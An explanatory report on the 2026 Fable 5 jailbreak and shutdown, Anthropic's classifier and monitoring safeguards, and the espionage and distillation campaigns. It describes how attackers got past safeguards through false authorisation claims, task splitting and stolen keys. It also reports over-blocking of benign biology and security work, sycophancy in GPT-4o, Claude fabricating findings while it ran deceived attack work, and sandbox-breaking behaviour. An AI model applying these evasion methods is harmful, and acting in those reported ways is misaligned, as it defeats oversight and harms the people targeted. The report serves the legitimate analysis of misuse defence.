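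Anthropic had an interest in the test's outcome, but its claims are specific, and anyone who holds the Amazon report could check them. The bigger problem is that the tasks were easy. According to Luta Security, the Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but repaired it when asked to fix it, and the researchers then turned the output into test scripts through several manual steps. Finding a known or planted flaw in code that someone hands over is much easier than finding an unknown one in millions of lines. If every model passes, the test cannot show which is stronger. It does show that attackers could get the report's results elsewhere, but not what the same technique could have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder code.

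Stamos thought the shutdown removed little risk. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said that nobody could hand Fable the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask it for all the security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. Only the Mythos models could build complete attacks on their own. Mowshowitz suggested a test using real, unpatched software in which Mythos has found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 missed. Someone who does not know where the flaw is would look for it with Fable 5 and the Amazon technique, while others would look with the weaker models. If Fable 5 did better, the jailbreak would give attackers something new. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the only test it described used the flaws in Amazon's report.

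### The case for stopping first

On June 12, officials knew that people had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards but not how far the bypasses went. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says officials had received reports of successful jailbreaks by Amazon and several other companies. According to its summary of Anthropic's documentation for the model, AISI had developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. The Next Web reported that a well-known jailbreaker had also claimed success in a June 10 post on X. Anthropic thought it likely that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

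The next jailbreak might have been much worse than the one in Amazon's report. Only Fable 5's safeguards keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. According to Kahn, Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks on which AISI tests hacking. If a jailbreak had given users those abilities, no public model would have offered an equivalent, and Anthropic's comparison would not have reflected the danger. Mowshowitz, who opposed the order, relayed a version of this argument in which a bear gets out of its cage and eats only two flowers, but is still a worry because it is loose. He accepted the reasoning in general but thought that nothing had escaped in this case, because Fable is meant to fix code.

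Attackers would also have had a head start on defenders. Someone who has used a model to write a working exploit still has the exploit after the provider blocks the technique. It keeps working until defenders find the flaw and write a patch, and users install it, which can take weeks. Anthropic kept 30 days of Fable 5 traffic, so it might have been able to identify accounts that had used the technique, but it could not have taken the exploits back. By contrast, customers who lose a model for a few days usually regain most of its value when it returns.

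As a rough rule, shutting the model off before investigating makes sense if *p* × *D* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the bypass gives attackers abilities they cannot get elsewhere, *D* is the extra damage they could do while experts investigate, and *C* is the loss to everyone else from keeping the model off for that time. Even a 5% chance is enough if the damage would be more than twenty times the loss. All three quantities are hard to estimate, but *C* was unusually low because the model had been out for only three days.

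Mowshowitz reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. Although he thought the government's request was nonsense, he wrote that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down when asked and argued afterwards. He wanted companies to get used to complying first, because a later request might be well founded. He made an exception for cases where officials plainly know there is no jailbreak and the company might never get its model back.

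This is a good argument for a short pause but a weaker one for eighteen days, because *p* may fall as investigators learn more, while *C* rises with every day offline. A pause also needs a condition for ending it. The day after the order, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). But Stamos told Hendrix on June 16 that Anthropic had no idea what would satisfy officials. By contrast, he said, when an aviation regulator grounds an aircraft, the manufacturer knows why and what it must repair.

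The argument hardly applies to Mythos 5. Its users were organisations that Anthropic had chosen and that already had the model with fewer safeguards, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The better reason for withdrawing Mythos 5 was the worry that outsiders might gain access to it. Tom's Hardware reported that in April unauthorised people had reached the restricted model using information from a data breach. But officials could have asked Anthropic to cut off doubtful accounts and leave the rest running. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials relaxed the order first for Mythos 5, restoring access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies.

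### Why it costs more to withdraw an established model

Fable 5 was so new that few companies had built it into systems they relied on. Stamos thought this had prevented much worse disruption. He told Hendrix that if Opus 4.8 had been withdrawn instead, company systems would have failed all over the world. Most firms that run on a model have no automatic switch to a backup from another provider. Those that do often haven't tested it, and instructions written for one model may produce different results on another. Anthropic protested that the order recalled a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but that is how many people could use Fable 5, and far fewer can have come to depend on it in three days.

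The same danger may therefore justify withdrawing a new model but not an old one. If someone found a serious jailbreak in a model that hospitals had used for a year, the provider would have to weigh the harm from attacks against the harm from switching off the hospitals' software. Customers can reduce the harm from a shutdown by keeping a tested fallback, as O'Brien and colleagues advised in 2023. After the June order, Brian Hengesbaugh, a partner at the law firm Baker McKenzie, similarly told Bracy that companies should plan for losing an AI model as they plan for other business interruptions.

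Two early withdrawals caused little disruption because hardly anyone had had time to build anything on either system. In March 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay off Twitter within a day of launch, after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2022, Meta closed the public demonstration of Galactica, a model trained on scientific papers, after three days because it produced convincing but false scientific text. Meta had also published Galactica's weights, so people could keep running the model themselves after the demonstration closed.

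### A faulty update and an abused feature

OpenAI's rollback of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 was easier because the company had a good replacement. The update made the model behind ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse bad ideas, including dangerous ones. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later to limit the problem, and began restoring the previous version on April 28, which took about a day. The company did not need to know who its users were, because the update was bad for nearly all of them and they went back to a model they had used the week before. Fable 5's users also had older models to return to, but switching meant giving up abilities they wanted.

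Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, offered a capability with few legitimate uses. Around New Year 2026, people on X were using it to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed or in bikinis. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users. From January 9, Grok told others on X that image generation and editing were for subscribers, although its separate app and website still offered both for free. Payment makes users easier to trace, but it doesn't mean that the person in the photograph has consented, and the British government called the change insulting to victims. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and authorities in Britain and California opened investigations. On January 14, X announced that Grok's account there would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would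 block the generation of such images in places where they were illegal. The decision should have been easier than the one about Fable 5, because no profession needed the capability for its work and xAI did not have to sort good users from bad ones. Yet xAI took about two weeks to make it, under considerable outside pressure. Grok also still had to tell abusive edits from ordinary ones, and journalists who tested it over the following weeks could still get sexualised images of people who had not consented.

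## Fable 5's safety classifiers: judging a request when the user is unknown

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic still could not tell a programmer repairing their own code from an attacker looking for a way to break in. It could only classify their requests, so the model's safety classifiers apply the same rules to every member of the public.

At launch the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When they flag a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic had first planned to alter queries in a narrow set of cases without telling anyone, which would have left users unable to report mistaken interventions. It dropped that plan within 48 hours of a strong negative reaction, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

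Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the version released in September, describes a two-stage screen for cybersecurity. A probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity as it processes text, checks all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of harmful exchanges, including attacks that its own automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

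### Four categories of request

After Fable 5 came back, Anthropic published a list of which requests the cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, divided into four categories.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; sabotaging a power or water system through its computers | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences); writing code that exploits a flaw | Block everything until Anthropic can better limit access to "known good actors" |
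| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging; responding to a break-in | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some prohibited techniques, such as methods of getting past security software. It prohibits them anyway because they help attackers far more than defenders and often appear in real attacks.

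That reasoning does not work for high-risk dual use, where the same activity can be a crime or legitimate work. A penetration tester breaks into a system, gains higher access rights and moves from one machine to the next, because a test is only useful if it imitates a real attack. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in context: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The wording of a request cannot establish either, since an attacker can also claim to have the client's permission. The model itself is also not a reliable check on such claims. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did.

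Anthropic therefore blocks penetration testing for the general public, including testers with signed contracts. It does not count these blocks as false positives, which the system card for Fable 5.1 defines as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block", because the classifiers are meant to block penetration testing. A classifier can therefore have a low false-positive rate and still block all of one profession's ordinary work.

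Finding software flaws was the hardest activity to classify. Anthropic at first divided it by difficulty, treating flaws as low risk if other widely available models could also find them, since attackers wouldn't need Fable 5, and as high risk if only a top expert or a Mythos-class model would find them. The principle makes sense but is hard to apply, because nobody knows how well hidden a program's flaws are until someone has searched it. The dividing line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model.

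With Fable 5.1, Anthropic adopted a simpler rule, which lets anyone ask the model to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship it. A company's own programmers have its source code, while an outsider often has only the binary, so Anthropic regards binary searches as more likely to come from attackers. In effect, having the source code now serves as rough evidence of authorisation. This evidence is weak for open-source software, which anyone can download, and useless against someone who has stolen the source code.

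### The safety margin and the June classifier

No classifier separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly, so a provider has to choose between missing more attacks and blocking more honest users. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe. This means blocking some requests that it knows are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin.

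Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. The underlying model was better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other, so each missed attack could do more damage. Anthropic also wanted to release the model quickly. Waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed everyone's access to the model's other abilities. The company had already doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch.

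The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past the classifier and unlock only material that Anthropic blocks as a precaution. Anthropic considered the technique that Amazon's researchers found to be one of these, although US officials took it far more seriously.

Anthropic reports that the classifier it trained in June, with the government's help, blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to this one reported technique, not to jailbreaks in general.

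As a result, programmers had more routine coding and debugging requests blocked, although Anthropic lists both activities as benign. Some of these blocks were hard to avoid because the Amazon researchers' requests had looked much like ordinary programming work. A filter that stops nearly all requests like theirs will also stop some from people who only want their code to run.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

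Even a very accurate classifier flags mostly harmless requests if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests and 1 in 10,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious requests and 9,999,000 harmless ones. If the classifier catches 99% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, it produces 990 correct flags and 99,990 false ones. Roughly 1% of the flagged requests are therefore malicious.

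The general formula is:

share of flags that are malicious = (*b* × *c*) ÷ (*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the base rate, the share of all requests that are malicious, *c* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The table shows what happens to 10 million requests when these rates change. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real provider.

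| Malicious requests (*b*) | Caught (*c*) | Harmless requests flagged (*f*) | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 1% | 990 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,990 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.1% | 990 | 9,999 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.01% | 990 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 9% |
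| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 1% | 99 | 99,999 | 0.1% |

Reducing false flags greatly increases the share of flags that are correct, whereas catching every attack barely changes it. But even if the classifier flags only 1 in 10,000 harmless requests, half of its flags are still wrong. A second check on the flagged requests can help, as in Fable 5.1's two-stage screening. If it cleared 99% of the false flags and kept nearly all the correct ones, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 1% to about half. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because both checks are likely to misclassify the same requests, namely defensive work that looks like an attack.

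Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. If the true figure was close to 5%, and 1 session in 10,000 was malicious, then only about 1 in 500 flagged sessions was malicious, even if the classifiers caught every malicious session. The 1 in 10,000 figure is again an assumption.

With numbers like these, a provider cannot sensibly ban users automatically for a single flag. In the first example, it would issue bans over about a hundred harmless requests for every malicious one. False flags also accumulate as people send more requests. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of a false flag, someone who sends 500 in a month has a 99% chance of at least one, so the provider would soon ban most of its regular customers.

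Waiting for several flags before banning an account would protect most users flagged by mistake, since chance errors rarely accumulate on one account within a few days. But the rule could still ban a security analyst who works all day on subjects inside the safety margin and may collect dozens of false flags. It could also miss a thief with one stolen program, who may need only a few requests. Flags are more useful for choosing which accounts an employee should review or which users the provider should ask for more information.

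Blocking a single request is easier to justify because a mistake does much less harm. The harmless user gets an answer from Opus 4.8 and carries on. In the first example, blocking is worthwhile if the average malicious request would do more than about 101 times as much harm as one weaker answer does to an honest user. Help with a serious cyberattack would easily exceed that threshold, but help with a minor offence may not.

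### How the safeguards have held up in tests

The calculation above assumes that the classifier catches a fixed share of attacks, but attackers adapt. Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own coverage test, but a real attacker can rephrase a request after every block. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic and outside organisations therefore also have people and automated programs try to break the safeguards.

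Before Fable 5 launched, participants in an external bug bounty, which pays people for reporting weaknesses, spent more than 1,000 hours testing it without finding a universal jailbreak. One outside partner sent the model harmful requests about cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none of them. The partner sent each request on its own, so this test did not cover longer conversations in which a tester could build on earlier answers.

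Anthropic reported at launch that the UK AI Security Institute had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. These skilled government testers got further in a short time than the bounty's participants had in 1,000 hours, so a bounty's total hours are a poor guide to what the best-equipped attackers could do.

Anthropic does not expect to rule out universal jailbreaks. It wants to make them so slow and expensive to develop that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. At the end of June, it still knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

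Three outside organisations then tested Fable 5.1, and Anthropic published the results in September:

| Tester | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws | No universal jailbreak and no complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
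| Gray Swan | An automated attacker, used on 24 pieces of flawed code and 200 harmful or dual-use questions | No working exploit; useful information on two questions, both dual-use |

Trajectory Labs did produce a working exploit in four of its sessions, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1's help. Still, the sessions point to a limit of any provider's classifiers. They check only the traffic to that provider's own models, so the provider cannot see what the same person is doing with a competitor's model or one running on a private computer.

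Anthropic also uses its own automated attacker, which gets 400 calls to the model and can retry after a block. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. By September the company had found no evidence of a jailbreak it would rate as critical for either model.

These results are encouraging, but Anthropic hired the testers for Fable 5.1 and published their findings itself. Seventy-four hours is also much less than a criminal group or an intelligence service could spend. The more realistic trial began when Anthropic released the models to the public, and it depends on the company noticing when someone gets past the classifiers.

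### Catching what the classifiers miss

Anthropic combines the classifiers with other safeguards, so an attacker who gets past one still faces the rest. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, limits who can use the less restricted versions, and examines traffic afterwards for signs of misuse.

Training a model to refuse is not enough by itself. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off. The model's answers were harmless about 95% of the time without any standing instructions, and more than 99% of the time with the instructions it normally receives on Claude's website. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many failures were answers that discouraged drug use but included some practical detail. A determined attacker could still use the API without those instructions and keep asking.

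Reviewing traffic afterwards helps detect attacks that unfold over many requests. A message asking about a company's network may mean nothing on its own but look suspicious beside forty others about the same company. The 30-day retention rule introduced with Fable 5 makes such comparisons possible. It applied to all traffic to Mythos-class models, however customers reached them. Anthropic said that it would use the data only for safety, would not train models on it, would log all employee access, and would delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help Anthropic find and correct false positives.

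Thirty days of text is far too much for people to read. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic narrows it down. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to rate the conversation on whether the user may have asked for something harmful, what kind of harm it was, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra computation, because the model has already processed the conversation and only has to produce a few more words.

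On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. It wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Because the stronger classifier also makes mistakes, these figures do not show what share of real attackers the method finds. As in the example above, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false flags in 10 million harmless conversations. The urgency rating therefore matters, because it lets reviewers start with the worst cases without treating every flag as an accusation. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

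Many businesses dislike the 30-day retention rule that this kind of review depends on. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* told business customers that Anthropic keeps some data for longer than 30 days. It also noted that the 30-day period matches one in the White House's executive order on sharing new models with the government, which led customers to associate safety monitoring with possible government access.

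Anthropic has since looked for a compromise. According to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic still keeps data for 30 days by default, but it is preparing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards that will automatically monitor prompts and answers stored on the customer's own systems, so Anthropic need not keep a copy. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the model with no data retention. Real-time classifiers don't need stored text, but Anthropic cannot review these customers' old conversations when it learns of a new kind of attack.

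### Complaints about over-blocking

Security professionals started complaining soon after Fable 5 came out. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told CSO that during initial testing the system had sent routine tasks to Opus 4.8, including detecting intrusions, responding to them, and basic forensic work (reconstructing what an intruder did). *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on the French technology site Developpez.com, reported that researchers had similar complaints and said even simple code analysis set off the filters.

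Anthropic lists incident response and log analysis as benign uses, so what happened to Lee was a mistake by the company's own standard. CSO suggested that the classifiers might be flagging anything related to cybersecurity, without trying to separate good uses from bad. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 lends this some support. It says that the classifiers are effective at "detecting cyber use", and that Anthropic therefore found the model performing about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. But those tests cover skills such as developing exploits, which the classifiers are supposed to block, so they do not show how often defensive work gets through.

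Anthropic replied that it had expected the frustration and accepted it to make the rest of the model available. It argued that an answer from Opus 4.8 is far better than a refusal, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch. But the switches affect some users much more than others. Someone who uses Fable 5 to write marketing copy may never see one, while an incident responder may see several in an hour and be paying for a model they hardly get to use.

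Biologists faced tighter restrictions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic. In a small informal test, seconds0 put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from an academic exam set to Fable 5, and the classifiers blocked 43 of them. They blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120. With only 15 questions per subject, the gap between biology and virology may be chance, but a school biology question seems unlikely to help anyone make a weapon.

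In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). It continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had evidently come to see most of the blocks as unnecessary, and by then biologists had gone about two months without the model's help on ordinary questions.

### What changed with Fable 5.1 and 5.2

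Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on a sample of security-related traffic from older models, using a language model to pick out the purely defensive programming sessions. The classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's had, though still more than Opus 5's. Because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it used for Opus 5.

The November release reduced blocking further. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing on Claude's website and two of Anthropic's other products. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

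Loosening an existing classifier lets more attacks through, but a more precise classifier can block fewer harmless requests and still catch as many harmful ones. This is a large improvement for the people who were being blocked, but it would not make automatic bans safe. In the illustrative example, if false flags fell by 60%, from 1% of harmless requests to 0.4%, the malicious share of all flags would rise only from 1% to about 2.4%.

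The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged cybersecurity requests, and the newer Opus 5 now answers those on biology. An organisation that wants the full abilities has to apply for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model. Companies on Claude's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2, without applying. It scans their code for flaws and tracks whether their programmers have fixed them.

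## Attackers who passed as ordinary customers

A classifier can't easily identify an attacker who sends only requests that an honest customer might also send. In September 2025, Anthropic caught a group of spies who had told Claude they were testing their clients' security. Anthropic and the US government say that Chinese AI companies have used many thousands of accounts since late 2024 to copy American models by asking them questions.

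### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Spies used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that the group got into a handful of them.

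The operators chose the targets, and software they had written passed the work to Claude in small pieces. Claude mapped networks, looked for flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

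Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the operators falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was helping with defensive tests. Most of their tools were open-source programs made for penetration testing, which fitted the story.

Anthropic could see the requests, the answers and how fast they came, but not whether any target had agreed to a test. It also could not see the operators' own software, which kept track of the overall plan. The attack's sustained activity eventually set off Anthropic's detection. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any person could type. Claude was also taking in far more text than it wrote, a sign that it was reading stolen data. A real testing firm may have many clients, but rarely 30 of this size and kind at once.

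Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began prototyping a system to detect such attacks earlier. Claude had sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, which slowed the group down because the operators had to check its results.

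### Doubts about the evidence

Outside researchers had little evidence to check. Anthropic did not name the victims, and Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, was among those who complained that it had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that other organisations can search for on their own networks. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic had to correct its public summary, which first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second.

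The figure of 80 to 90% is hard to interpret because Anthropic calculated it from the pace and volume of activity on its own service, and acknowledges that it can see only how people use Claude. If the operators spent weeks choosing targets, writing their software or studying the stolen files, the estimate understates the human share of the whole campaign.

Later cases make the 2025 account more plausible without confirming its details. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) that every kind of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, now works in a similar way. One of the attackers was a Russian espionage group, whose malware Anthropic listed by name. Microsoft had published its own report on one of the group's methods in July. The hackers in these cases used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so withdrawing Fable 5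 would not have stopped them.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is legal and common. Providers distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. But Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Whether a request breaks these rules depends on who is asking and what they will do with the answer. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a request that breaks the rules but that any business might also send, which asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning.

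In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In a later letter to two US senators, Anthropic described a larger campaign and blamed operators affiliated with the technology company Alibaba and its AI lab, Qwen (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

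| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic reported about the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods and coordinated timing; data attached to the requests led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of different types; data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff |
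| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Timing matched the company's public product plans |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million, from April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Almost 25,000 accounts |

The Alibaba traffic averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which would be unremarkable for a programmer. The traffic was probably not spread evenly, but the average shows how a very large operation can look ordinary in each account's records.

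Many of the accounts belonged to commercial services that resell access to American models. One ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from its other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Anthropic has a similar difficulty with any app that stands between it and the end user, but an honest app maker can label each user's requests, while these resellers wanted to hide their customers.

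Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been targets of distillation attacks. Both reported attacks in February, according to Lawfare, and Google described one that involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies said the copying had gone on since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not the same as saying that Beijing directed it.

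The advisory also said that some requests came through intermediaries that "automatically obfuscate user metadata to avoid detection" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Without that metadata, a provider cannot easily link one account to another. Other access looked more like normal business. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that the agencies accused the companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. The provider then sees a paying subscriber but not how many people use the subscription or who they work for.

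### What the companies and Chinese officials replied

None of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. The Chinese foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears". According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them. The commerce ministry also defended distillation as a neutral technique and said American companies use it too, including on Chinese models.

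The ministry had made much the same case in July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models to build Kimi K3. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the statement in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries.

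Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, said that Moonshot drew on Fable in developing K3. Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, according to Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Xia joked that researching, distilling, training and releasing a leading model in 15 days would be a Guinness record. He left out the three days in June when Fable 5 was first available, and Moonshot could have trained a nearly finished K3 on Fable's answers. Still, the dates make it unlikely that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

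Outsiders cannot check most of the providers' evidence because it consists of private account records. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, provides some independent evidence from more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turning them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and using those to train an Alibaba model further. Alibaba's own researchers published a paper in 2025 on using OpenAI models to generate training material. These documents establish that Chinese developers train models on answers from American models, but not that the companies ran the fraudulent accounts. They also show that a useful set of answers can be small, and a provider would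 have little chance of noticing 5,000 requests among millions.

Sources also disagree about how much the copying matters. One US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with better engineering, data and model design. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitment.

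### Four different failures

These attackers got past the providers in several ways, and a check that stops one may do nothing about another.

The fraudulent accounts relied on false identities, which a provider can make harder to create by checking new customers more carefully. In February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Two months later, the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began, using about as many accounts as the three earlier campaigns combined. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, said that the leading companies' efforts against misuse had met with "mixed success" and that they had to weigh prevention against easy access. A small business that wants to try a model for an afternoon may be unwilling to send its registration papers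 first.

A customer can prove who they are and still lie about what they plan to do. In one of the criminal cases that Anthropic described in September, an attacker claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 through HackerOne, a platform where companies reward people who report flaws. The payments supposedly came from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the attacker could have shown a provider a genuine record of paid security work. The 2025 spies falsely claimed to work for security firms, but even a real job at one would not have given them permission to attack their targets.

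Attackers can also take over a trusted customer's account. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group, known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, stole AI API keys, which work like passwords for programs, from one of their targets. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain and continued an attack on a non-profit organisation. The provider's records would have linked the attacker's requests to the key's innocent owner. A thorough identity check on the owner would not have helped, because the owner was who they claimed to be.

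An attacker can get help with a harmful task by splitting it into harmless-looking parts, whoever owns the account. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt gave the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a strong model with good safeguards and the easier, harmful parts to a weaker model with fewer safeguards. For tasks such as writing hacking scripts, the pair succeeded much more often than either model did alone. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), Brown and colleagues found that splitting also helped with tasks that leading models refused and weaker ones could not do. They recommended defences that take a user's earlier requests into account.

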